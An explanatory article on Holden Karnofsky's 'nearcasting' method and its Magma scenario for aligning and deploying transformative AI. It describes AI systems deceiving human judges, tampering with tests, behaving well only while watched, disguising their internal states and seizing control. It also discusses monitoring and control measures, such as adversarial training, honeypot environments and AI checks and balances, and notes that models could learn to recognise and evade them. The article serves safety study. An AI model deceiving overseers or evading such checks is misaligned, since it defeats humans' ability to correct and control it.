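# Nearcasting as a method of planning for transformative AI that is built soon

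## What nearcasting is and where it came from

Nearcasting is a way of planning for very powerful AI. The planner supposes that such AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's, and asks what the company that builds it, its rivals and governments should do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed and named the method in August 2022.

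Karnofsky explained his practical reason for nearcasting in the series *AI Strategy Nearcasting*. He believed that AI might change the world radically within this century, but he found it hard to say what anyone should do about it, because many actions that would help under one theory of how events will unfold would do harm under another. For example, starting a new AI company with careful people in charge seems wise if what matters most is who builds the technology first, but it seems reckless if avoiding a rush matters more. A funder deciding on grants needs some idea of which theory is closer to the truth. That depends on questions such as how serious the danger is from AI with aims of its own, which nobody can say much about when the technology may be an unknown number of decades away.

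### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is common. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, cites predictions that AI will affect human civilisation at least that profoundly, and within decades. Karnofsky usually has a more specific system in mind, which he calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"). PASTA could do essentially all the human work that scientific and technical progress now requires. On his blog, Cold Takes, he argues that AI of this kind will probably arrive before 2100 and could set off an explosion in productivity, which is why he thinks this may be the most important century in history.

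Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are called *timelines*. Before the series began, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) roughly defines an *aligned* system as one that pursues the objectives people would want it to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and how it reasoned. A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The *alignment problem* is the technical problem of building powerful systems that are not misaligned. It arises because developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, rather than writing in goals by hand. A system trained this way may learn something other than what they meant to teach, such as how to look good.

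Specialists disagree widely about how likely alignment failures are to drastically reduce the value of the future. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents put the chance below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly today's abilities to far beyond human ones. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022) sketches a range of possibilities. In the most extreme, an AI system that improves itself goes within weeks from "not very capable at all" to being able to take over the world. In a fast but less extreme takeoff, five to ten years separate a world of ordinary economic growth from one in which the economy at least doubles every year. In a slow takeoff,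 clear and widely accepted signs appear well over a decade before any point of no return. These differences matter a great deal for planning. Someone who expects takeoff to last weeks has reason to work directly on alignment and on the habits of the few leading organisations, while someone who expects a decade of warning can hope that public debate and governments will help.

### Caution and competition

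Karnofsky's standard example of theories that give opposite advice is the "caution" frame and the "competition" frame. People who take the caution frame worry about haste. They most fear a world run by misaligned AI, followed closely by one in which rival states or coalitions with extremely advanced technology race to outgrow or attack one another. They would build trust between major powers, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and try to gain time for alignment research. People who take the competition frame care about who leads, so they might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries or help a company with wise leaders to move faster.

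A success for one group can easily be a setback for the other. Karnofsky took both outlooks seriously, but he expected most people to overrate competition, partly because helping the good side win is more inspiring than avoiding a shared accident, and partly because building AI quickly is lucrative. Neither outlook implies a single policy. For example, someone who cares most about caution might still want one country to hurry now so that it has a long enough lead to slow down later.

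Much of the disagreement stems from differing views on how hard alignment is. If it takes a great deal of time, racing raises the chance of the worst outcome no matter who wins, but if it is easy, who wins is the larger concern. Karnofsky found a few things that seemed worth doing on any view, including technical alignment research and efforts to make governments more thoughtful and inclusive. Most of the large decisions remained open, including whether to speed up or slow down any particular developer.

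### The definition and the analogy with nowcasting

Karnofsky defines nearcasting as trying to answer the key strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that the key events happen "in a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's". This assumption is meant to make the questions answerable by narrowing them. One version of it is that transformative AI arrives soon and comes from methods like those that AI companies already use. A *nearcast* is one worked scenario of this sort.

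The name comes from nowcasting. FiveThirtyEight, an American website known for its election forecasts, published a "Now-Cast" that estimated who would win an election if it were held that day. This is easier than forecasting the result on election day, because it doesn't require guessing how the rest of the campaign will go. A nearcaster similarly skips the intervening years to avoid guessing how training methods, companies and laws will have changed by 2050. Karnofsky thought imagining transformative AI today was "a bit much", so he settled for a world that resembles today's. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, he later compared the approach to asking what destination a ship is pointing at now before asking where it will end up.

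A reader pointed out a weakness in the analogy in a comment on the first post. Election forecasters have a record of past successes and decent feedback on their mistakes, and a nowcast extends that record a little, but nobody has a comparable record for transformative AI. The commenter thought nearcasting hadn't earned its name and proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. This is a fair criticism of the name, because nearcasting uses the simplification that makes a nowcast tractable but lacks the data that makes one trustworthy.

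### From a research question to a series

An earlier form of the idea appeared on 24 February 2022, when Karnofsky published a list of research questions he considered crucial and badly neglected. He estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people in total to work on such questions full-time. One question was how difficult alignment would turn out to be, and he suggested approaching it from what he called an "anytime alignment" perspective.

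The researcher imagines it has suddenly become clear that someone could develop transformative AI within a few months using today's techniques, and writes down the specific practices the developer should adopt. Karnofsky sketched a plan that this might produce, in which the developer first picks a helpful task for the AI, such as a specific kind of safety research or advising people on strategy. Before full training, the developer runs small "sandbox" experiments, trying different things until a specified behaviour appears. Broader training begins only after that, with limits on what the system can do in the meantime. The researcher then estimates the probability of catastrophe under the plan, shows the work to people who disagree, and revises the plan to address their reasons. Karnofsky did not claim that so sudden an arrival was likely, only that it was imaginable.

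Another item on the list concerned what a developer should do when it is close to building transformative AI. In the scenario, an AI company is at least 95% confident that three months of affordable scaling would produce a "virtual scientist" able to automate research. Aligning it with confidence would take at least another year, and rivals may or may not be just as close. Should the company build the system and hope for the best, approach its rivals, or go to its government? If it approaches either, what should it show the rivals or ask the government for? Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser called this kind of question the *AI deployment problem*. At the time, Karnofsky knew of no plausible proposal for what a company in that position should generally try to do. The nearcasting series would use the same imaginary company to examine both how a developer might align its systems and when it should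 use them.

Karnofsky took the company, Magma, from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, describes Magma training a single very powerful model in the near future, and argues that without special precautions the likely result is an AI takeover. Most earlier discussions of alignment had dealt abstractly with the difficulties of aligning any AI, such as stating human values formally. Cotra described how a company might train powerful AI with existing methods, and showed at which steps the training could go wrong. Karnofsky regarded her analysis as an example of nearcasting.

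Cotra said she did not expect events to happen this way. She often pictured the story in the late 2020s, but her best guess involved slower progress and a more gradual transition, and she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at only "more than" 5%. She chose the faster scenario because it was simpler to explain and because she thought the main arguments would also apply to more likely cases. She deliberately left out most of what people might do to prevent a takeover, and said Karnofsky would address that.

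Karnofsky's *AI strategy nearcasting*, the post that gave the series its name, appeared on 25 August 2022 and laid out the method and the scenario. A post on alignment followed on 29 August and described measures that Magma, the scenario's fictional AI company, might take to keep its systems safe. In September, Karnofsky turned to deployment and added a second fictional actor, IAIA, an international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. A March 2023 post considered how such a scenario might end without catastrophe.

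### What Karnofsky claimed for the method

Karnofsky listed three benefits of nearcasting and called all of them speculative. The most modest is that a nearcast gives later thinking a place to start. Once planners have a view on what to do if transformative AI arrived in a world like the present one, they can ask how the future will differ and whether each difference changes the advice. For example, if they expect researchers to be able to read a model's internal workings by the time transformative AI arrives, they can check which of the nearcast's precautions would become unnecessary.

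He also thought that worlds in which transformative AI comes early deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify. In those worlds the nearcast's assumptions are most likely to hold, and people have the least time to think as events unfold, so thinking done in advance is more valuable. Most of the world would also be taken by surprise, so the efforts of the few who were already paying attention would matter more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an early arrival is one in ten, and an hour of preparation does ten times as much good if arrival is early as it does if arrival is late. The early case then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected value of the hour, and the late case 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so preparing for the less likely world is a slightly better use of time. This result depends on the factor of ten. A shortage of time makes a ready plan more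 valuable but also limits how much of it anyone can carry out, and Karnofsky did not try to estimate the net effect.

People can also repeat a nearcast. If they ask every few years what they should do if transformative AI were about to be built, their answers will change as the world does, and they may learn from comparing them. Karnofsky could easily imagine people learning more this way than by persistently trying to perfect one plan for a best-guess future in which the technology is, say, 30 years away. He did not consider this a good feedback loop, but it appealed to him because AI strategy has hardly any others. Until transformative AI exists, no outcome can show whether a nearcast's advice was right, but planners can check its premises, for instance by asking whether companies still train their systems in the way it assumed.

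Karnofsky's major reservation is that people are arguably quite bad at analyzing hypothetical futures of any kind. Most of the knowledge that humans can be proud of rests on observation and experiment, which a nearcast cannot provide. He expected the conclusions to deserve far less trust than good work in the natural sciences, and any nearcast to "look pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight.

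He still thought that people do too little of this work. He found the evidence that they are bad at it thin, and past futurists did not use many of the methods forecasters now recommend, such as giving numerical probabilities. More generally, he put little weight on the track record of a style of thinking, because he found such records inconclusive. He argued that almost every rule about good inquiry has been broken by some good inquiry, and that many valuable innovations came from people who took up a neglected question and simply tried to be reasonable. That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the reasonable people who took up neglected questions and got nowhere are forgotten. It gives people a reason to try this work while few others have, but no reason to trust the results.

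Karnofsky thinks part of the skill is telling the robust features of a scenario from the incidental ones. It is reasonable to predict that the average global temperature will rise over the coming decades, but very hard to predict whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. In technology, he feels better about predicting what will be possible at a given price than which products people will use. He is therefore more comfortable predicting that AI able to automate science would have enormous consequences than predicting how self-driving cars will fare, which depends on regulators and markets. He did not claim to have a well-grounded method for making this distinction. Climate scientists can use tested physics and long temperature records, whereas a nearcaster has to judge which parts of the imagined world are reliable enough to base a decision on.

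## Choosing the assumptions of a nearcast

A nearcaster first has to decide which near future to plan for. Assuming that transformative AI is built soon, in a world like today's, leaves open who builds it, how they train it, how far ahead of their rivals they are and how much warning they get, and the advice depends on all of these. Karnofsky settled these questions in August 2022 with five assumptions about Magma, many of which he took from Cotra.

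Magma is a single AI company whose leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA within about a year. They will train it on many kinds of task by rewarding what human judges approve of. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without worrying much that a competitor will release something similar first. Otherwise, the world has changed little since 2022.

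Karnofsky writes about this scenario in the present tense and drops most of his usual caveats. When he writes that the alignment problem is difficult, he means that it is difficult in the scenario he finds easiest to picture.

### One developer

Naming a company lets a planner ask what that company should do with its staff, its money and the model on its servers. Otherwise the planner can only say what "society" should do, which nobody is in a position to carry out. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky doesn't expect Magma and IAIA, his imaginary international agency, to be the only actors that matter, but he thinks readers can mostly work out what others should do from what he writes about these two. He also assumes that both do what they can for humanity's long-run future, and that each believes this of the other. He calls this setup relatively rosy, but prefers it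 because it brings out many strategies that might be possible.

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, who wrote a long extension of the Magma nearcast, suggested that the company that spends the most on safety may not end up with the safest system, because alignment is partly a matter of luck. This is easy to miss when planning for one company. Suppose Magma has a 10% chance of producing a fully aligned system and a rival has a 4% chance. There is a 90% chance that Magma's system is not fully aligned, and a good test will usually reveal this. If it does, the rival's untested system is the better bet, so Magma should want the rival to go first.

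The plan changes more if three developers are level. If one pauses for a year, the other two carry on, so the pause achieves little. But if all three agree to wait, they can use whatever lead they have over the fourth developer. The most urgent question is then how they could make such an agreement and check that everyone was keeping it. In the Magma nearcast, the most urgent question is what one company should do with the time it already has.

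Some planners would prefer developers to have similar capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario in 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one principle of the deal is to let companies in several countries reach comparable capability so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. Karnofsky instead assumes that one project has at least a modest lead, and asks how to use it well.

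Lifland and Siegmann also asked, without answering, how Magma's strategy would change if it were a government. Some differences are easy to guess. A company that wants a rival to slow down can offer a merger, a stake in its own success or shared research, whereas a government can pass a law. The law would apply only on the government's own territory, and foreign rivals may see a state project as a military threat and speed up. A government that has restrained its domestic companies also only has to stay ahead of foreign ones.

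### Near, but not yet built

Karnofsky assumes that Magma's leaders know roughly how close they are to building transformative AI. The planner therefore has a definite period to plan for, and can sort precautions into those Magma must take before training, during training and before release.

This assumption is generous, because real executives would probably disagree about how close they were. Those who wanted to press ahead would also have a reason to play down what the system could do. Alternatively, executives could use up their lead by waiting in response to a false alarm, which would make it harder to persuade anyone to wait again.

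Karnofsky also assumes that Magma hasn't already built transformative AI without noticing. If it had, every precaution planned for before training would come too late, and the first task would be to contain a system that was already running. Magma may not get clear signs that this has happened. Cotra argues that by the time people have uncontroversial evidence that models are both inclined and able to take power, a takeover attempt may be months away or may already have happened.

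The length of the warning also matters. If it is shorter than the safety work would take, as in Karnofsky's earlier example of the virtual scientist, the company has to decide whether to hold back. But with a warning of ten years, the planner would again have to guess what companies and training methods will be like a decade later.

### Training by human feedback on diverse tasks

Cotra uses the term *human feedback on diverse tasks*, or HFDT, for the most straightforward way she could imagine to build transformative AI with very little innovation in techniques. In her story, Magma trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist could do from a desk with a computer. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do in a given situation. Finally, Magma uses *reinforcement learning*: it sets Alex a task, scores the result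 and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks include maths puzzles, games, programming and business advice. Human judgment is central to the scoring, although the judges may rely on a good automatic measure where one exists, such as a game's score. Karnofsky simplifies all this to giving the AI a thumbs up or a thumbs down until it becomes very good at getting a thumbs up.

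Once planners know how a system learns, they can look for where the learning might go wrong. For example, human judges make mistakes, so Alex will sometimes score better by misleading them than by being honest. Magma can train better judges, or test whether Alex cheats when it has the chance.

Cotra made three assumptions of her own: that HFDT would keep working as models grew, until they could automate science; that companies would race ahead without pausing; and that they would take only basic precautions against a takeover. Karnofsky kept the assumption about HFDT, but his Magma is willing to wait and to take unusual precautions, because he wanted to know what such a company could achieve. Cotra did not defend the HFDT assumption, and acknowledged that the method might not work at all. For instance, the necessary models might be too large to afford, or developers might fail to come up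 with tasks that were hard and varied enough.

Assuming HFDT also leaves out other routes to transformative AI. A company might chain together many small, specialised models, score a model entirely by automatic measures, or give feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour. Cotra excluded this last approach from her basic version of HFDT because nobody had yet used it successfully to train a leading model.

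If automatic tests supplied most of the scores, Magma would have to worry less about a model that misleads its judges and more about one that exploits badly written tests, so improving the tests would help more than improving the judges. This might also change how worried people are, since Cotra reported that many researchers saw a high risk of misalignment in fully automatic scoring but were mostly optimistic about human feedback.

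### Six to 24 months of lead

Magma has a lead of 6 to 24 months, so it has to decide which precautions are worth the time. If any delay meant that a competitor released the same kind of system, Magma could do little by holding back, and with unlimited time it could keep testing until it was sure.

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, the figure covers only the period in which nobody else is likely to deploy systems comparable to Magma's first transformative ones. The whole scenario could take longer, because Magma spends much of it trying to stay ahead.

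Karnofsky gives two possible sources for Magma's lead. Magma may have more money, better algorithms or more talented staff, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is. The source matters because good security can protect a technical lead but won't help if a cautious competitor changes its mind.

Suppose the lead were six weeks instead of a year. Magma would have little time to retrain a large model, let alone invent new ways of checking it. It could run the tests it already had, limit what the system could do and decide whether to release it. Most other useful steps would involve outsiders, such as asking rivals to wait or going to the government. A developer that expects such a short lead should do its safety research and negotiate any agreements well before the lead begins.

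*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts four plans by the amount of political will and the lead time it provides. Strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. If the US government secures the lead, that time falls to one to three years. A leading company relying on its own advantage has two to nine months and aims to hand work over to AI quickly, even if the handover is "janky". If the company's leaders have little interest in misalignment risk, a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

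Lifland and Siegmann questioned whether a lead of 6 to 24 months is likely. Companies might cooperate and so have more than two years, or they might want to compete and also spy on one another, leaving the leader with less than six months. They included this possible argument in a list of questions for further research and did not try to show that it was correct.

The argument is plausible, but it treats cooperation as all or nothing. Companies might agree to wait and then fall out after a year. Rivals might also hold back out of caution, without any agreement. Spying doesn't always close the gap at once. A company that steals research ideas still needs the chips and staff to use them, although one that steals the finished model needs much less. Greenblatt's ranges for a company and for the US government both overlap with Karnofsky's. Greenblatt's ranges are planning assumptions, so they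 aren't evidence of how common middling leads will be, but by his figures 6 to 24 months is generous for a company acting alone.

Middling leads are worth studying even if they are rare, because a developer's own choices probably matter most there. A developer with a six-week lead can do little, while one with a ten-year lead can recover from many mistakes. A planner who thinks middling leads are rare should write one nearcast with a three-month lead and another with a three-year lead, and see which precautions appear in both.

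### Few other changes in the world

Karnofsky allows for some progress before transformative AI arrives. Researchers may have improved on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and AI may have many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect. But models still gain their abilities through trial and error, and people still understand little of what happens inside them. AI can't yet fully automate science or give anyone something like a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Economic growth hasn't passed 30% a year, very roughly ten times the current global rate.

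These limits let the planner work with familiar companies, budgets and governments. If the world economy grew at 30% a year instead of 3%, it would double in under three years instead of about 23, and a plan based on today's budgets and chip supply would be badly out of date by the end of a two-year lead. If someone already had a decisive strategic advantage, Magma's plans would depend more on what that actor would permit than on its commercial rivals.

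The models' opacity affects the plan more directly. Since nobody can reliably read a model's goals, Magma has to judge the model largely by its behavior, and it may behave well because it knows people are watching. With reliable tools for reading its goals, Magma could inspect the model directly and would need fewer elaborate tests.

The assumption also makes it easy to overlook AI systems slightly weaker than the transformative one. In a world with many such systems, people would have had more experience with powerful AI, and the systems might help. Cotra thought this could be the most important exception to her claim that her arguments carry over to more realistic scenarios. Models almost as intelligent as Alex might supervise it better than humans could, although she thought turning this into a workable strategy would be far from straightforward.

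### Why these assumptions imply a fast takeoff

If transformative AI is about a year away and the world still looks much as it does today, it must then change radically and very fast, rather than over a decade in which AI gradually speeds up research and economic growth. In Cotra's version, science moves at roughly its present pace until Magma deploys Alex. Copies of Alex then increase the supply of top researchers by orders of magnitude, and decades of innovation take place within months.

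In a slow takeoff, the AI systems built a year before transformative AI would be nearly transformative themselves, and would already have changed research and the economy a great deal. A planner who expects a slow takeoff therefore can't assume both that transformative AI is near and that the world has hardly changed.

Karnofsky called this a key way reality was likely to differ from his scenario. He expected the transition to be much faster than most people imagine, but not quite this fast. Cotra also expected a more gradual transition. Companies would train and improve large models continuously over many years, with no real line between deploying one model and training the next, and would already be using Alex's weaker predecessors to automate parts of research. This complicates the analysis, but she was not convinced that it makes the situation much safer.

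Karnofsky kept the fast takeoff partly because it is easier to picture. The planner can focus on one crucial period, when most things are still familiar, and on a few very high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a very powerful system. He thought it best to start there and then extend the analysis to a world in which a company decides, for the twentieth time that year, whether to release something slightly more capable and dangerous than what is already out. He also argued that takeoff would probably be faster in the scenarios he thought most worth preparing for, those in which transformative AI arrives early.

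Starting with the simpler case is reasonable, but the lessons may not carry over. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 releases has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A company that would refuse to take an 18% risk in one decision might still approve all 20 releases, because 1% never seems alarming enough to stop. Gradual progress also lets the company learn from each release before the next, which a single decision does not allow. A nearcast built around one big decision therefore gives little guidance on how to limit the total risk of many small ones, or how to use what the company learns along the way.

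### A specification for a new nearcast

A new nearcast needs the same kinds of assumption, along with a date. "A world like today's" means something different in 2026 than it did in August 2022. Anyone who reuses the Magma scenario without checking its date may therefore change several assumptions without noticing.

It also helps to write down in advance what observation would invalidate each assumption. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a related point about a plan from Google that depends on eight conditions and fails if any one of them does. The essay proposes listing each of a plan's actions with the condition it depends on. A nearcaster who does this can see which advice to reconsider when an assumption fails and which to keep.

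The entries also affect one another. For example, replacing the company with a government probably changes the lead, and a longer warning makes it harder to assume that the world is unchanged. The table lists the entries for Magma, with suggested observations that would invalidate each one.

| Entry | What to specify | The Magma nearcast | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who makes the decisions, and with what powers | One leading AI company | A government takes over the project, or rivals draw level |
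| Date stamp | The month that counts as "today" | August 2022 | A later development changes any other entry |
| Method | How the developer trains the system | Human feedback on diverse tasks | Leading developers come to rely mainly on another training signal |
| Lead | How long the developer can delay, and why | 6 to 24 months, from greater resources or cautious rivals | A rival is ready to deploy a comparable system within six months |
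| Warning | How near the system is, and who knows | About a year away, and Magma's leaders know | An existing model proves able to automate research, or the year passes without one |
| Background world | What has and hasn't changed since the date stamp | Opaque models, growth below 30% a year, no decisive strategic advantage | Researchers can reliably read a model's goals, growth passes 30%, or one actor can overpower the rest |

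## Working through how the developer would align its systems

Once the scenario is fixed, a nearcaster can ask what would go wrong if Magma trained its model in the obvious way, and what Magma could do about it. Without a scenario, these technical questions would be too vague to answer. Cotra took up the first question and Karnofsky the second.

### Cotra's argument that the obvious approach leads to takeover

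Cotra argues that, on her assumptions, AI systems would more likely than not seize control from humanity. In her story, Magma's basic precautions are to reward Alex for behaving well, look for bad behaviour and train out whatever it finds. She expects these to fix everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a model that deletes a customer's code, but she worries about the problems that remain.

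Training on many hard tasks gives Alex a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make long plans. Magma wants both, because a model without them couldn't do research. But Alex also comes to understand its own position, which Cotra calls *situational awareness*. This comes in degrees. A character in a video game has none, a dog can learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a literature student may know exactly how a professor's politics affect the marking. Cotra expects Alex to have more of it than the student, because the judges' ratings reveal a lot about what they like and what they miss, and because a model that can automate AI research has to know how people train models like itself.

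That knowledge also helps Alex exploit the judges' mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by keeping quiet. Magma's judges presumably hold some false beliefs just as firmly. Alex could also flatter the judges, or make a supply chain cheaper to run from day to day but more fragile in a rare shortage, and they might not notice the fragility.

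Training reinforces whatever scores well, including deceit. In the resulting strategy, which Cotra calls *playing the training game*, Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly disregards what people want whenever that earns more reward. Hiring more thoughtful judges only changes which mistakes Alex can exploit. Honesty would score as well as gaming only if Alex never saw a chance during training to earn more reward through deceit, and even then training would not favour honesty.

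In the lab this does limited damage, much like people flattering their bosses and teachers. It becomes dangerous when Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, and they transform science faster than anyone can follow. Cotra compares Magma's staff at this stage to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for crude results such as rising profits. Eventually the copies could get more reward by taking control of the rewards than by doing the work.

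Cotra thinks a takeover is also likely if Alex cares about something other than reward, because most aims are easier for a model to pursue when nobody can retrain it. Alex might turn out to care about people, but good scores would give Magma little reason to expect this, because a benevolent model that played the training game would behave in the lab just like a model with any other long-term aim.

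Suppose that Magma catches Alex in an early, clumsy attempt to get round its security. The obvious response is to give that behaviour a large negative reward and search for anything similar. Alex might learn not to seize control, or it might learn only not to try while Magma can still punish it. Both lessons fit the training equally well, because nobody can penalise a takeover that succeeds. In either case the bad behaviour stops, and Magma loses its warning signs. Cotra notes that optimists and pessimists could both take the disappearance of these problems as evidence for their view.

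The weakest step in this argument goes from "deceit sometimes scores better" to "Alex adopts deceit as a general strategy". Training might instead produce a patchwork of habits, with flattery on some topics and plain honesty on most. Some people suggested to Cotra that honesty or obedience might be especially simple for a model to learn. She replied that it seems brittle to bet that deep learning will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to move it past a strategy that predictably scores lower. Her argument gives Magma good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't establish what training would produce. Karnofsky considers the training game reasonably likely. If it is unnatural for AI systems, he thinks alignment becomes a much more ordinary matter of finding bad behaviour and training it out.

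### What Magma should want from its systems

Karnofsky's more cautious Magma wants systems powerful enough to help with work such as alignment research and computer security but very unlikely to attempt a takeover.

Ideally these systems would be fully aligned, which Karnofsky calls *value-aligned*. It is very unclear how to train for this, since people don't know what they would want if they understood far more. Karnofsky therefore lists other properties that might be easier to aim for. An *honest* system gives non-deceptive answers to relatively straightforward questions. Magma could ask such a system whether a proposed plan would leave particular people safe, informed and free from manipulation. A *corrigible* system lets people alter it or shut it down.

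A *legible* system helps people follow its reasoning. If asked to design a much cheaper solar panel, an illegible system might produce baffling software and step-by-step instructions for factory workers, and point out that its instructions have worked before. A legible system would explain the engineering well enough for a human team to work out the rest of the design.

All of these properties are hard to train for, largely because a system can appear to have them when it doesn't. If Magma rewards answers that seem honest to its best judges, a system might learn only to seem honest. If Magma rewards a system for accepting shutdown in tests, the system might accept shutdown only when it has no reliable way to resist. Karnofsky would still train for every property on the list, at least superficially, because he sees no path that clearly secures any of them.

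Lifland and Siegmann think Magma may have to choose between desirable properties in its systems. If making a system twice as legible made it 100 times less capable, the trade would probably be bad, because the system could no longer do much of the work Magma needs. They also point out that some combinations of properties may be enough. For example, a corrigible system with imperfect values need not cause a catastrophe as long as Magma can tell that its values are imperfect.

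### Rewarding the right behaviour

The most direct answer to Cotra's argument is to stop rewarding deceit. Suppose Alex writes a program that seems to work but also tampers with the testing environment so that it appears faster than it is. If the judges miss this, they reward the tampering along with the program. Karnofsky calls the goal of avoiding such mistakes *accurate reinforcement*.

Magma could break the program into small pieces that a judge can check reliably. It could use *debate*, in which one AI system argues that the program is sound, another argues that it isn't, and a human or a third system decides between them. It could also look for ways to share what Alex knows with the judges, so that they can see the problem themselves. Or it could spend far more time on each judgment, which is practical only if Alex can learn from a small number of them.

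Karnofsky expects some errors to remain despite these measures. For kinds of bad behaviour that are especially hard to spot, he suggests that Magma compensate with *skewed reinforcement*, an extra-large penalty whenever it catches them. Even perfect rewards wouldn't guarantee good behaviour in the outside world, because nobody knows how a system will generalise from training.

### Preparing for situations that training cannot include

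That gap matters most when Alex first gets a real chance to take power. Magma can't safely test this by giving Alex such a chance, but it can use *adversarial training*, in which people or other AI systems search for inputs that make Alex misbehave and then penalise the misbehaviour.

Karnofsky gives an example of how far this could go. Magma finds and trains out bad behaviour in the worst 1% of cases, then does the same for the worst 1% of what is left, and so on for five rounds. In a sense, this deals with all but the worst 0.01⁵, or one ten-billionth, of the behaviour that training would produce. He adds that the chance of a catastrophe in deployment could still be much higher than that, because deployment brings opportunities that were absent from training.

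If the method works well, Alex might come to avoid dangerous behaviour altogether, or at least to treat every apparent opportunity as a probable test, but if it works badly, Alex learns to recognise the tests. Karnofsky worries about this even if Magma does an enormous amount of ordinary adversarial training. He would worry much less if researchers could get *relaxed adversarial training* to work, which is Paul Christiano's name for simulating inputs that nobody can produce. For instance, researchers might find out how a language model would continue a text that began with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, without having the proof. They might be able to simulate a real opportunity to escape human control in the same way.

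Magma should also give its systems as few real opportunities to misbehave as possible. This generally means good computer security, less autonomy for the most capable systems, and supervisors who are hard to manipulate. For example, Magma might ask a system for a clear guide to developing a technology, which people can evaluate, instead of telling the system to develop it. Restricting these opportunities limits the damage a misaligned system could do. It may also make misalignment less likely, because a system that is never rewarded for an exploit during training is less likely to learn to look for them.

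### Testing without training away the evidence

Karnofsky wants Magma to keep checking whether its alignment measures are working. It might spend 100 times the normal effort re-examining a piece of code that has already passed review. It might also revisit early training episodes with better AI tools than existed at the time, which could reveal deceptions that the original judges missed.

His advice on what to do with the results follows from Cotra's point about warning signs. If an audit finds a serious problem, Magma should probably conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn others, rather than just penalise the behaviour and move on. Responding this way to a single audit could use up much of Magma's lead of 6 to 24 months.

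Magma can also try to tempt a misaligned system into revealing itself. Karnofsky imagines placing a system in a virtual world that it is capable of taking over completely but not of escaping. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the world and then shut it down, whatever the system does. A system that wants control has a reason to take it, since Magma won't punish it. It could still behave well in the hope that a later AI system would succeed in a real takeover and repay it, but it would be giving up a certain gain for a later, doubtful one. Lifland doesn't think this reasoning would hold for very advanced systems, although he expects the problem to arise only late in their development.

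Magma could also experiment on weaker systems, where varying the size of its models, the accuracy of their supervision and the severity of penalties might reveal regular patterns in when misbehaviour appears. Karnofsky thinks these patterns would be more useful for identifying dangers than for proving safety. The systems that matter most, which understand their situation and have a real chance of overpowering their supervisors, are unsafe to experiment on.

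### Reading internal states and limiting what systems can do

Karnofsky thought that a tool for reading a model's internal state, if researchers found one, might be more useful for testing than for training. If Magma penalises a model whenever its internal state looks dishonest, the model may learn to make that state look honest. A model that was never trained with the tool has not been under this pressure, so a test is more likely to reveal its true state. Lifland and Siegmann suggest keeping two tools that work as differently as possible, using one for training and the other only to check whether the model has learned to disguise its internal state.

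Magma could also build systems whose limits make them less dangerous. A *myopic* system cares only about immediate results, so it has little reason to deceive people now for the sake of a later opportunity. A *process-based* system is rewarded for producing plans that make sense to people, regardless of what happens when the plans are carried out, so it has no incentive to tamper with the outcome. It can increase its reward only by influencing the person reading a plan, which Karnofsky thinks is easier to guard against.

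Lifland is sceptical about process-based systems because a system rewarded for plans that look good still has an incentive to make bad plans look good, and plans for more advanced tasks are harder to check. He also doubts that small, checkable steps can add up to the best reasoning. He argues by analogy that a million chess players rated 1500, about club level, could not combine to beat one rated 2800, the level of a world champion. Karnofsky himself thought limited systems were unlikely to be enough for everything Magma needs, but that they might still help to supervise stronger ones.

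### Using AI systems to check one another

Karnofsky considers *AI checks and balances* central to Magma's approach. Magma would train a variety of systems with different abilities and incentives, and have them check one another's work for deception, security holes and mistakes. The effort spent on safety could then grow along with the systems' abilities. Also, if Alex can deceive a human using an ability that humans lack, a second system with the same ability may notice the deception.

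Someone still has to settle disagreements between the systems. If one system accuses another of deception, either could be lying. Sometimes Magma can check the claim objectively. For example, if a critic claims that a certain input makes a program fail, Magma can run the program on that input. In other cases, people may not understand the dispute, or may favour whichever side argues more persuasively. Karnofsky thinks that if misleading arguments easily beat valid ones, checks and balances become "an uphill battle", though Magma would at least learn that it had a serious problem.

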